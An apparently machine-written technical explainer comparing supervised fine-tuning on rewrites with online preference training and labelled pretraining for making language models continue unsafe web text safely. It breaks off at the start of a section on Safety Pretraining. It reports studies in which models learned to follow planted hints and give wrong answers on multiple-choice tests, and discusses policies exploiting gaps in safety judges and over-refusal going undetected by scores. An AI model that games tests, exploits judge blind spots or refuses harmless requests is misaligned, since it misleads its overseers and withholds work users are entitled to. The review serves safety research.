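# Supervised fine-tuning on rewrites or single samples compared with preference training for safe text generation

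## The methods compared and the experiment that compares them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, in a phase called pretraining. Some of those documents contain abuse, threats or instructions for doing harm, and the model learns to write such things too. Developers usually correct this in a later phase, post-training, mainly with two kinds of method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate texts that someone has chosen as good examples. In preference training, it is given two texts for the same prompt, one marked as better, and training shifts its probabilities towards that text and away from the other.

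Both kinds of method also work on raw documents, before a model has become an assistant. *Self-Improving Pretraining* (Tan, Dhuliawala and colleagues, January 2026), from Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, compares them in that setting. It uses the same small model, collection of unsafe web text and set of tests throughout, and varies whether the model learns from texts by a stronger model, samples of its own, or a judge's verdicts on several candidates.

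### Continuing an unsafe text

Suppose a model receives the first half of a forum thread in which the posters have spent a page abusing a minority, and has to write the next hundred words. A satisfactory continuation contains nothing harmful and also reads like something that could follow on that page. Meeting both requirements is harder than meeting either one alone, because a model can sound natural by copying the thread's tone, or avoid harm by producing a row of commas.

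The prefix is the text the model has to continue, and the continuation ("suffix" in Tan and colleagues' paper) is the text that follows it. The original continuation is the one in the source document.

Deleting unsafe documents from the training collection removes both the harmful continuations, which nobody wants the model to imitate, and the harmful prefixes, which the model will still receive whenever a user types or pastes one. A model trained only on clean documents has seen no examples of text that turns from abusive to decent. Tan and colleagues base their argument on this point, and they cite earlier work on chatbots by Xu and colleagues (2020) for the claim that filtering leaves a model unable to handle unsafe input. Rewriting a whole document into a harmless version has the same drawback, since it cleans up the prefix too. Tan and colleagues instead leave the prefix as it is and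 change only what the model learns to write after it.

This argument is a prediction about how models generalise, and one could also predict the opposite, that a model that has never read abuse may be unable to write it, whatever the prefix. The Meta study includes a partial test, a baseline trained on a cleaner corpus.

Other researchers have tried other methods at the same early stage. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes interleaving safety tags and short reflections with the training text. It also lists filtering, rewriting, tagging and reinforcement learning towards safe continuations, and describes reinforcement learning as a method developers could combine with its own.

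Safe continuation is not always the right aim. Tan and colleagues give the example of a writer who needs unsafe dialogue for the villains in a film script. They suggest that control tokens, special markers that switch a behaviour on or off, may suit such cases better than removing the model's ability to produce unsafe text.

### What each method trains on

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is a continuation sampled from it. A rewriter is a stronger model that replaces an unsafe or poor continuation with a better one, called a rewrite. A judge is a model that scores one text or picks the better of two. The training judge provides the learning signal, and the evaluation judge measures the result after training. A preference pair is two continuations of the same prefix, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

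Most of the methods share a single loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For a prefix $x$ and a target continuation $y$ of $N$ tokens, the next-token loss of a policy $\pi$ with parameters $\theta$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before it. At each position the policy assigns some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss adds the negative logarithm of that probability. A token to which the policy gave probability 0.5 costs about 0.7; a token to which it gave 0.01 costs about 4.6. The average runs over all the prefixes and targets in the training set. Other names for the same thing are likelihood training and negative log-likelihood (NLL) training.

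The formula has no term for harm, so if $y$ is a slur, the loss falls as the slur becomes more probable. It also has no term for text to avoid. Other continuations become less probable only because the probabilities must sum to one. Such training can therefore teach safety only through the choice of $y$, and several of the methods differ only in that choice.

Plain next-token training uses the original continuation as the target. SFT on rewrites keeps the unsafe prefix and uses the rewriter's text as the target. SFT on one rollout uses a single, unchecked continuation sampled from the current policy. Judge-filtered likelihood, which the Meta study calls RF-NLL (RF for "reward-filtered"), collects several candidates for a prefix and trains with the same loss on the one the judge scores highest.

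Online direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a different loss, which raises the probability of the chosen text in a preference pair relative to that of the rejected text. "Online" means that the pairs are built during training from fresh rollouts of the current policy. In the Meta study, the highest-scoring candidate becomes the chosen text and the lowest-scoring one the rejected text. The candidates can be rollouts, the original continuation or a rewrite. Tan and colleagues picked DPO over GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, partly because DPO can learn from texts that the policy did not write.

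Neither form of SFT needs a judge while the policy is training. Judge-filtered likelihood does, and so does every variant of online DPO except the one that always uses the rewrite as the chosen text and the rollout as the rejected text.

### The design of the Meta study

The policy is a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Tan and colleagues trained it in two ways. For continued training, they started from the pretrained model and ran 2,000 more steps with 256 prefixes per step. For training from scratch, they reset the weights, raised the learning rate a hundredfold and ran 21,000 steps. In both cases, the continuation is 128 tokens long, or somewhat under 100 words, and the prefix and continuation together fit into 2,048 tokens.

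The experiment compares the methods on text from RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. Tan and colleagues drew 257,154 training samples from it, selected for unsafe content. They included a document if it met ordinary quality rules (at least 50 words, an average word length between three and ten characters, few symbols), contained at least five curse words, and came from a web domain on a blocklist. This filter would exclude a guide to poisoning someone if it had fewer than five curse words, so the unsafe text in this experiment leans towards foul language and away from dangerous information.

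Tan and colleagues split each document at a random point into a prefix and a continuation, so some training prefixes are harmless parts of otherwise unsafe documents. For the validation and test sets, they also had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, classify each prefix eight times, and kept only those classified as unsafe every time.

For contrast, Tan and colleagues used 983,520 samples from SlimPajama, a version of RedPajama filtered more strictly for safety and quality.

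The 2,000 steps of continued training cover 512,000 samples, about two passes over the RedPajama selection. Assuming the same data and batch size, the 21,000 steps from scratch work out to about 5.4 million samples, or about 21 passes. By the same calculation, 2,000 steps of continued training on SlimPajama would cover only about half of its samples. Especially in the from-scratch regime, the model is trained repeatedly on the same quarter of a million profane documents, and it has no other text from which to learn English.

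In the safety experiments, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters as the training judge and used GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluation judge. The training data for the policy, the judge and the rewriter do not overlap.

The study is useful because, in continued training, the safety variants start from the same weights, use the same kind of text and are evaluated on the same tests. A large difference between two of them therefore probably comes from the targets and the loss.

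A gap of a point or two between methods should carry little weight. The paper mentions random seeds in many places, but these are for repeating the judge's verdict on a finished text. Tan and colleagues report no repeated training runs for these experiments, so the study does not directly measure how far a score would move if they trained the same model again. The only indication is that two of their tables give safety scores 1.6 points apart for what looks like the same recipe, without an explanation.

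Tan and colleagues also do not report a comparison at equal compute. The continued runs all have the same number of steps. In one step, plain next-token training processes 256 documents, while the main recipe for online DPO also generates sixteen rollouts for each prefix and has the judge score them all. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is slower, particularly with rollouts, and argue that training methods should be built to exploit future growth in computing power. That may be right, but it is still unknown how well a plain run, or SFT on rewrites, would have done with the same compute.

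### The four measures

Tan and colleagues measure generation quality as the trained model's win rate against the untouched base model. They use 1,000 ordinary prefixes from the SlimPajama test set and 1,000 unsafe ones from the RedPajama test set. For each prefix, both models write 128 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. Given the prefix and both continuations, the evaluation judge picks the more coherent one; if both are coherent, it picks the one that is more factual and otherwise better. It does this eight times per prefix. The score is the average over all verdicts, and the base model scores 50 by definition.

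The standard error, calculated from the 1,000 prefixes, is at most 1.6 points, so a win rate of 49 or 51 is indistinguishable from no change. The win rate also measures only relative quality. A rate of 80 means that the judge preferred the new text to that of a weak 1.4-billion-parameter model in four cases out of five, but both texts could still be poor. The judge's criteria don't include safety, so a vicious continuation can beat a harmless one if it is more fluent.

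The safety score is the percentage of generated texts that the evaluation judge calls safe, by majority vote over several verdicts. It is a weighted average over five datasets:

- unsafe prefixes from the RedPajama test set;
- RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web that tend to draw toxic continuations;
- ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups;
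- the "safe" half of XSTest, which consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process;
- the "unsafe" half of XSTest, whose questions really do ask for something harmful.

The third measure, "standard evaluations", averages accuracy over eight tests of reading, commonsense reasoning and general knowledge, including HellaSwag, the two ARC sets and MMLU. It shows whether a method has damaged the model's general ability. The fourth is a factuality score, again a weighted average over five datasets. Tan and colleagues use it mainly in separate experiments that train for factuality, and do not use it to compare methods for safety.

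The safety score needs more careful reading than the other three. The judge sees only the generated text, not the prefix, with the instruction "Please tell me if the text is safe or not". But whether a continuation is safe often depends on the prefix. "Yes, and the sooner the better" is harmless after a question about lunch but not after a call for a massacre, and a judge without the prefix has to give both the same verdict. A continuation that quotes a slur to condemn it may also look less safe without its prefix than with it.

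The safe half of XSTest consists of harmless questions meant to catch models that refuse too readily. The judge sees only the answer, without the prefix, and will call a refusal safe, so a model that refused every one of these questions could get a perfect safety score on them. The score therefore cannot detect over-refusal. This is a small concern for a base model that only continues text, but a larger one for any method that teaches a model to steer away from its prompt.

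Tan and colleagues use the same safety prompt for the training judge, for the evaluation judge, and for GPT-OSS-120B when it picks the unsafe test prefixes. For methods that train with a judge, the evaluation therefore partly measures how well the policy has learned that prompt's notion of safety, including any gaps in it. Methods that train without a judge do not get quite the same advantage.

Using a different and larger model for the evaluation helps somewhat, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of when a cheap safety judge can serve as a reward, found that classifiers built to flag unsafe text and general language models acting as judges fail on many of the same texts. Of ten cases that humans had labelled as confident misses, where the judge gave a wrong verdict with high confidence, other language-model judges caught at most one, and frontier models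 did no better. Ten cases is a very small sample, but if the pattern is general, a policy may drift towards texts that the training judge wrongly passes and the evaluation judge passes too.

### What plain next-token training achieves

The study has four baselines: the unmodified base model, two models made by continuing its next-token training, one for each corpus, and a model trained from scratch with next-token prediction.

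| Model and training text | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Standard evaluations | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 76.9 |
| Continued on SlimPajama | 49.0 | 44.9 | 46.8 | 77.0 |
| Continued on unsafe RedPajama text | 54.5 | 52.6 | 47.9 | 75.5 |
| From scratch on unsafe RedPajama text | 1.3 | 2.4 | not reported | 85.2 |

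The base model's average safety score of 76.9 is fairly high for a model with no safety training, but its scores vary widely across the test sets. The judge rates 88.1 per cent of its continuations safe on RealToxicityPrompts, 68.0 per cent on the unsafe RedPajama prefixes, and only 39.5 per cent on the harmful questions of XSTest. GPT-OSS-120B unanimously labelled the RedPajama prefixes unsafe, yet the same judge rates about two thirds of the continuations safe when it sees them without the prefix. Some of these presumably continue the unsafe passage without using offensive words.

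Continued training on SlimPajama partly tests the case against filtering. After half a million cleaner samples, the model's safety score is almost unchanged, at 77.0 against 76.9, and the model is worse at continuing unsafe prefixes, where its win rate drops to 44.9, about three standard errors below 50. Both results fit the claim that clean text does not teach a model to continue unsafe text safely. However, the evidence is limited because the base model had already seen unsafe material when it was pretrained on a general corpus, so this run cannot show how a model would behave if it had never seen any. A proper test would train one model from scratch on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then give both the same unsafe prefixes. The Meta study does not provide this test, since its from-scratch experiments all use the unsafe selection.

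Continued training on the unsafe RedPajama text lowers the reported safety score slightly, to 75.5. Tan and colleagues find this unsurprising given the training data, though the drop may be surprisingly small after two passes over documents picked for their profanity. It is even doubtful that there was a drop. Tan and colleagues also report this model's score on each of the five datasets, and recalculating the average with weights that reproduce their averages for other models gives about 76.8, practically level with the base model. Quality rises a little on both kinds of prefix. The safest reading is that plain training on this text, at this length, leaves the model's safety roughly unchanged. That makes it a fair baseline for the other methods in continued training, since a large rise in safety is unlikely to come from the additional training alone.

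The from-scratch model was trained only on text that Tan and colleagues selected for being unsafe, repeated some 21 times, yet it scores 85.2 on safety, more than eight points above the base model. It also writes very badly, winning only 1.3 per cent of comparisons with the base model on ordinary prefixes and 2.4 per cent on unsafe ones. The small amount of training explains much of this. Tan and colleagues describe the baseline as a model trained on RedPajama continuations. If the loss covered only the 128 continuation tokens in each sample, the whole run works out to about 690 million target tokens, many of them repeats, which is very little for learning a language.

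The safety score is likely high because harmful writing takes some competence. A threat, for example, has to be intelligible, and a judge will find nothing harmful in a jumble of half-sentences. A model can therefore score higher on this measure by getting worse at writing, without learning anything about safety.

Tan and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is much more capable than the small base model but also comes from ordinary pretraining. Its quality win rate is 66.1, and its safety score is 71.0, about six points below that of the small base model. From best writer to worst, the three models score 71.0, 76.9 and 85.2 on safety. They also differ in training data, and three models are too few to establish a rule, but this is the order one would expect if fluency by itself lowers scores on this test.

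A safety score from the Meta study is therefore hard to interpret without the win rate. Even with both, a model that scores 90 on one and 70 on the other has not necessarily produced many continuations that are both safe and good, because the two scores are averages over different sets of prompts. Scores from the two regimes are also not directly comparable. The baseline for any method that starts from scratch is 85.2, so a score of 85 there would mean no progress, while in continued training it would be a gain of about eight points over the base model.

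## Supervised fine-tuning on rewritten continuations

SFT on rewrites applies the ordinary next-token loss to an edited continuation and leaves the prefix as its author wrote it.

### From an unsafe prefix to a safe target

An invented forum post, milder than much of the real training text, shows the steps. The prefix is "My neighbour is a brainless pig and his dog barks until three every morning. If it wakes me again tonight I am going to". The original continuation is "throw a brick through his window and see how he likes it." The rewriter receives both parts and returns "call the council in the morning and see how they handle noise complaints." The policy receives the prefix, with the insult still in it, and the rewritten continuation as its target, but never the original continuation.

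Training then goes through the target word by word (strictly, token by token). Suppose that after this prefix the policy gives "throw" a probability of 0.10 and "call" a probability of 0.02. If the target were the original continuation, the loss on the first word would be 2.3, and training would make "throw" more probable. Because the target is the rewrite, the loss is 3.9, and training makes "call" more probable. The policy then predicts the second word from the prefix plus "call", the third from the prefix plus "call the", and so on. Over many such documents, the policy should learn that abuse in a prefix need not lead to abuse in the continuation.

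For this to work, the loss should exclude the prefix. If it covered the whole post, the policy would also learn to write "brainless pig". *STAR-S* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety rules, explicitly does this. Some of its examples open with flawed reasoning, and the loss covers only the better reasoning and the answer that follow. Tan and colleagues describe the rewrite as the target and the prefix as what comes before it, which suggests that they also exclude the prefix from the loss.

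### How the rewriter learned to rewrite

Tan and colleagues built their rewriter from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Because that model already had safety training, it refused to rewrite unsafe text, so they had to fine-tune it for the task. Training the policy on those refusals would presumably have taught it to interrupt forum threads with apologies.

Their prompt asks for a continuation that fits the context and improves on the one provided. The rewriter should correct factual errors, replace unsafe text with the safest text that is still useful, and copy a continuation that is already good. To help the rewrite follow smoothly from the prefix, the prompt repeats the prefix's last five words just before the rewrite begins.

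Tan and colleagues then trained the rewriter with GRPO. For each prompt, the rewriter produces sixteen attempts, each scored by a reward, and training makes the attempts that score above average more probable. The training set contained 73,080 continuations from RedPajama. A larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had judged each continuation safe or unsafe eight times, and Tan and colleagues kept only those with unanimous verdicts.

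The reward depends on that label. Write $x$ for the prefix, $y$ for the original continuation and $\hat{y}$ for the rewrite. If $y$ is safe,

$$R_{\text{safe}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and if $y$ is unsafe,

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(J_{\text{qual}}(\hat{y}, y \mid x) + J_{\text{safe}}(\hat{y})\right)$$

Here $J_{\text{qual}}$ is a judge's verdict on whether the rewrite continues the prefix better than the original does, and $J_{\text{safe}}$ is its verdict on whether the rewrite is safe when read without the prefix. Both are averaged over five runs. A rewrite that the judge calls safe all five times and prefers to the original twice scores (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. A rewrite gets the full reward only if the judge finds it both safe and better in all five runs. Because the formula averages the two scores, a fluent but unsafe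 rewrite can score 0.5, as much as a safe one that never beats the original.

On safe text, the rewriter earns no reward if it changes even one comma in 128 tokens. The untrained model earned the reward on about one in ten safe continuations. After training, the rewriter's output shared about 98 per cent of its tokens with the original on safe text. On unsafe text the overlap was around 63 per cent, close to its level before training. Some of that overlap consists of words like "the" and "and", which any two passages share, but the rewriter was evidently editing unsafe passages and seldom replacing them.

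Rewarding exact copies protects the policy from learning to be cautious everywhere. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of how to make a model refuse only selected kinds of request, includes a baseline fine-tuned on refusals alone, with about 700 examples for each model and category of harm. That baseline became more likely to refuse requests well beyond the target category. In SFT on rewrites, the copied passages counteract this tendency because most harmless text keeps its author's original continuation.

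SFT on rewrites needs no judge while the policy is training, but judges shaped the targets at two earlier points. The 70-billion-parameter model labeled which continuations were unsafe, and the fine-tuned judge then scored the rewriter's attempts to fix them. The rewriter learned from these labels and scores which passages to copy and which to change. If the judge missed, say, politely expressed contempt, the rewriter may have learned to leave it in place, and the policy will imitate it. Training on rewrites can't lead the policy to exploit further gaps in the judge, as training on the judge's scores of the policy's own rollouts might, but the policy still learns to reproduce whatever gaps the rewriter found.

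For the same reason, part of the advantage that judge-trained methods have on the safety score probably reaches SFT on rewrites as well.

### Safer text of the same quality

In continued training, SFT on rewrites reaches a safety score of 86.5. Plain next-token training on the same documents scores 75.5, or roughly 77 on the recalculated average, so the gain is ten or eleven points. SFT on rewrites averages 48.4 on standard evaluations, slightly above the base model's 47.6.

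| Training | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continued training* | | | |
| Plain next-token training | 54.5 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| SFT on rewrites | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Online DPO, rewrite always chosen over rollout | 53.6 | 83.1 | 77.7 |
| Online DPO, judge ranks original and rollout | 55.7 | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| Online DPO, judge ranks rewrite and rollout | 60.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 |
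| *From scratch* | | | |
| Plain next-token training | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
| SFT on rewrites | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |

The table includes every online DPO variant in the main ablation that uses two candidates per prefix. SFT on rewrites scores higher on safety than all three, by 4.0 to 8.8 points, though the smallest margin would need repeated training runs to confirm. The comparison with the first DPO variant is the most informative, because that variant also uses rewrites as its chosen texts but scores nearly nine points lower. On quality after unsafe prefixes, all three DPO variants score higher than SFT on rewrites, by a much wider gap.

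SFT on rewrites also takes much less compute. The rewriter processes each of the 257,154 training samples once, producing about 33 million tokens, and developers can store the results and reuse them for a second pass or another model. Online DPO needs a new rollout each time a prefix comes up in training. In the two variants with a judge, the judge also assesses each rollout five times for safety and five times for quality, with written reasoning. Tan and colleagues remark that training on rewrites and original continuations alone might not be much slower than plain next-token training. The compute total for SFT on rewrites should include training the rewriter, which took 500 steps on 64 GPUs, compared with 2,000 steps on the same number of GPUs for the DPO policy. That is a considerable overhead in an experiment this small, but it would be a very small share of the total in a full pretraining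 run.

When a model is trained from scratch, using rewrites raises the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, but the text remains very poor. Incoherence probably accounts for much of the 85.2 but not for the further 11.5 points, because both models write about equally badly. The increase is most likely because the model trained on rewrites saw little abuse in its targets and so uses fewer curse words. Rewrites cut the unsafe share by more than three quarters from scratch (14.8 to 3.3 per cent) and by a little under half in continued training (24.5 to 13.5 per cent). The base model had already learned to write abuse during its original pretraining, and 2,000 steps of good examples did not fully undo that.

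SFT on rewrites hardly changes quality, which may be because most targets are identical to the original data or nearly so. This is an inference from how the rewriter was trained, as Tan and colleagues do not report how many targets were plain copies. When a continuation is already safe, the rewriter gets the full reward for copying it exactly and none for improving it, even if the text is dull, rambling or badly spelled. Many continuations in the training set are probably safe, since a long document can meet the threshold of five curse words and still contain long stretches without any. Even the edited targets keep much of their original wording. SFT on rewrites would then be plain next-token training with the worst passages replaced, and its quality should match that of plain training. The results fit this explanation, as the differences of about two points are within the noise of the measure.

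A rival explanation is that 2,000 steps of imitation at a low learning rate would not raise quality much even if every target were excellent. Training the same policy on the output of a rewriter that improves everything would distinguish between the two explanations, but the Meta study did not include this experiment.

### Bounded by the rewriter

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for language models, analyzes training on good examples alone. If a developer removes all the bad examples and weights the good ones by their reward, the objective becomes the ordinary cross-entropy between the weighted data and the model. This objective has a maximum, which makes training stable, whereas lowering the probability of bad examples without limit can wreck a model. But the model reaches that maximum by reproducing the data, so without bad examples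 the objective favors a model that stays close to the source of the data.

In SFT on rewrites, the data come from the rewriter and the web pages it copies, so a policy that learned perfectly would write only as safely as the edited corpus. With a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a rewriter of 8 billion, the policy may fall well short of that limit. The limit would matter more for a developer training a model as strong as the rewriter, and anyone training the strongest model available has no stronger model to do the rewriting.

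The lack of bad examples also makes the training signal less precise. In the barking dog example, the policy learns that "call the council" is a good continuation. As the probability of that continuation rises, "throw a brick" and "ring the landlord" both become less likely. The loss doesn't mark the brick as worse, even though ringing the landlord is as harmless as calling the council. The policy has to infer from thousands of documents what the targets have in common and what they leave out.

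How well supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improves safety depends heavily on the training texts. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared several datasets for the safety fine-tuning of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. One dataset, STAR-1, improved safety consistently across categories of harm, while two others, SafeChain and R2D-R1, had little effect or reduced safety. The benefit also varied between model families, which *Beyond SFT* links to differences in architecture and pretraining data. SFT on rewrites gained ten points in the Meta study, but that study tested only one rewriter with one policy, both Llama models, and a different pairing might gain noticeably less.

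### Errors the policy never sees

During training, the policy predicts each token of the rewrite given the rewriter's earlier tokens. During generation, it predicts each token given its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that once a model's output departs from the kind of text it was trained on, every later prediction depends on a context that training may not have covered.

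Small errors at each token add up quickly. If the policy had a one per cent chance at each token of writing something the rewriter never would, about 72 per cent of its 128-token continuations would contain at least one such token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that the resulting deviation grows with the length of the text and that the model inevitably ends up hallucinating. "Inevitably" seems too strong, given how many usable assistants have been trained with SFT. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) claims more moderately that SFT is especially vulnerable where the training text differs sharply from what the model would write itself.

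SFT on rewrites has a partial defence here, because Tan and colleagues cut documents at random points, so some prefixes stop in the middle of a threat. If the cut in the example fell after "I am going to throw a", the rewriter would have to make the sentence harmless, perhaps by continuing with "party for the whole street, and he can listen to that until three." The policy would then get some practice in recovering from a bad start. But a person wrote that bad start, and a small model also goes wrong in other ways, such as repeating itself or becoming incoherent, which rewrites of web pages don't teach it to recover from.

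A second weakness concerns where in a target the learning takes place. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses fine-tuning on refusals to harmful prompts. It assumes that the untrained model already continues a refusal consistently once the refusal has begun. The tokens after some early position $t_c$, in a response of $T$ tokens, then contribute a gradient (the push that training gives to the model's parameters) smaller than

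$$\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}\,(T - t_c)$$

where $\epsilon$ is small if the assumption holds well. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, each later token contributes at most about 0.14. Most of the learning would then go into the first few words, and a model that got past them without refusing would have little to hold it back. The same bound applies to DPO at the start of its training, so preference training does not automatically escape the problem. It probably affects rewrites less than refusals. After "I'm sorry, but" the rest is easy to guess, whereas after "call the" the policy still has plenty to learn.

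The standard remedy for exposure bias is to train the model on its own text. In on-policy distillation, a smaller model writes the continuation and a stronger one supplies the preferred next token at each point. *DistillLens* (2026) reports that such methods give better results than training on fixed text from the stronger model but usually train more slowly. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) argues that training on fixed text and training on the model's own text each suffer from an exposure bias. In the second case, this is presumably because the stronger model has to choose the next token in clumsy passages unlike anything it would write.

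Using a model's own text does not make up for poor targets. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the quality of the chosen answers in preference pairs and the share of the data that the model had written itself. Including 10 per cent of the model's own text raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat answers, from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. These results are for preference training and general helpfulness, but they suggest that a developer with a weak rewriter should improve the rewriter first.

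### Imitation and practice compared

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, come closer to testing these limits directly, using questions and answers instead of web documents. They first taught a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a senior researcher at MIT had endorsed it, the model gave that answer. They then tried to remove this behavior by several methods, with matched numbers of prompts and training updates.

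One of these, Prefix-SFT, closely resembles SFT on rewrites. It cuts a cheating response short, appends a corrective sentence, sound reasoning and the right answer, and applies the next-token loss only to the appended part. Another, PEARL, also starts from partial cheating responses, but the model writes the rest itself and is trained on the result with reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises it. PEARL mixes these attempts with ones that start from the bare prompt, the only kind ordinary GRPO uses.

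The exploit rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the hint but, with it, gets wrong in the way the hint suggests. He and colleagues measured it after the repair and again after training the repaired model on 2,000 new examples of cheating, to see how well the repair would last. The results for GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Method | Exploit rate after repair (%) | After 2,000 new cheating examples (%) |
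|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers | 5.9 | 35.5 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 35.4 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 21.8 |

The rate was 70.3 per cent before the repair, so imitation alone removed most of the fault. Starting from bad beginnings did not make the repair last longer when the model only imitated a given recovery, and neither did practising on its own text when it always started from a clean prompt, but combining the two did. This fits the view that a model needs to practise recovering from bad beginnings in its own words, but does not prove it. PEARL also penalises wrong answers, which neither form of SFT does, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the practice from that of the penalty.

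PEARL's lead over SFT was proportionally larger for a fault with no single trigger. He et al. trained a model on insecure computer code, after which it gave harmful replies to 29.5 per cent of unrelated, open-ended test prompts. SFT on general safety examples cut this rate to 3.8 per cent, but it rose to 14.8 per cent after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2 per cent throughout.

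On the smaller Qwen3-4B, plain SFT withstood the 2,000 new cheating examples better than PEARL did. He and colleagues attribute this to repair data that precisely targeted the hint. With ordinary GRPO, the exploit rate stayed at 74.8 per cent, and accuracy on questions without a hint fell to 25.1 per cent. A short round of SFT beforehand prevented this failure, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a model that nearly always cheats produces hardly any.

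The Meta policy resembles both cases. Abuse on the web has no single trigger, and neither did the harmful replies that followed training on insecure code, where PEARL had its clearest lead over SFT. But the policy is even smaller than Qwen3-4B, and early in from-scratch training it produces few continuations worth rewarding, whereas rewrites give it usable targets from the first step. Tan and colleagues did not retrain their finished models on unsafe text, so it is unknown how long the gain from 75.5 to 86.5 would last under such training.

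## Rewriting and labelling a whole pretraining corpus

The Meta policy was trained on rewrites only after it had learned to write abuse in ordinary pretraining. Other researchers rewrite or label documents throughout the pretraining corpus and keep next-token prediction as the loss. They argue that habits from pretraining are hard to remove later, so developers should deal with unsafe text before a model learns from it.

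### Control tokens

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of doing this on models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each model trained on 3.32 billion tokens. In the toxicity experiments, the text came from the Pile, an open collection, and a small classifier, Detoxify, estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. The reward $R$ of a sentence is the negative of that probability. Two other sets of experiments covered personal data and Python code style.

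Besides plain likelihood training, they tested five objectives:

- Filtering drops every document whose average reward is below a threshold and repeats the remaining ones until the model has processed the same number of tokens.
- Conditional training keeps all the text and puts a control token, "good" or "bad", in front of each sentence.
- Unlikelihood training treats good sentences as usual but lowers the probability of each token in a bad one, by maximising $\log(1-\pi_\theta)$ where plain training maximises $\log \pi_\theta$.
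- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-probability of each sentence by $\exp(R/\beta)$, so toxic sentences count for less.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting from $R$ the reward that the model itself predicts.

Conditional training gave the best overall balance between clean output and general ability. For a document $x$ with sentences $x^1, \ldots, x^n$ and control tokens $c^1, \ldots, c^n$, it maximises

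$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta\left(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n\right)$$

Training is still next-token prediction, but on labelled text. The model learns what kind of sentence follows "good" and what kind follows "bad". At generation time, Korbak and colleagues prompted the model with "good" and blocked both tokens from the output. They labelled a sentence "good" only if the classifier's estimated probability of toxicity was below roughly 0.06 per cent.

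The average toxicity of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 with plain likelihood and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the samples, which may make the result look better than it is, as the shared safety prompt may in the Meta study. The models also generated the samples without a prompt, which is easier than continuing an abusive page. In a harder test, another language model wrote prompts to provoke toxic replies and improved them over ten rounds. Conditional training still produced less toxic replies than plain likelihood, by up to a factor of ten, but every model's replies became more toxic from round to round without levelling off.

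The two regression methods improved only slightly on plain training. This may be because they still train the model to imitate toxic text. In the toxicity experiments $\beta$ was 1, so a sentence that the classifier scores as certainly toxic still gets $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent, of the weight of a harmless one.

Unlikelihood training is the only one of the five methods that directly lowers the probability of unwanted text. It was by far the most robust method against the adversarial prompts for toxicity. But it did badly on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where conditional training scored slightly higher than plain likelihood training.

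All five objectives need the classifier only once per sentence, before training begins, so there is no need to sample continuations from the policy or have a judge score them. As with SFT on rewrites, the policy can learn the classifier's existing mistakes but can't exploit new ones. Detoxify has about as many parameters as these policies, so by a common rule of thumb, labelling a text takes about a third as much compute as training on it. This fraction shrinks as the policy grows.

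Korbak and colleagues also tested whether labels could be introduced later in pretraining. They took models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of their training on plain likelihood and switched them to objectives with feedback for the rest. None matched the model that had used conditional training from the start. The average number of detected items of personal data per character was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. Models that used labels earlier also trained on more labelled text, so the result does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

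### Safety Pretraining, step by step

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea at a larger scale in *Safety Pretraining*, training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens of mostly educational web text, code and mathematics. Their method has four steps.

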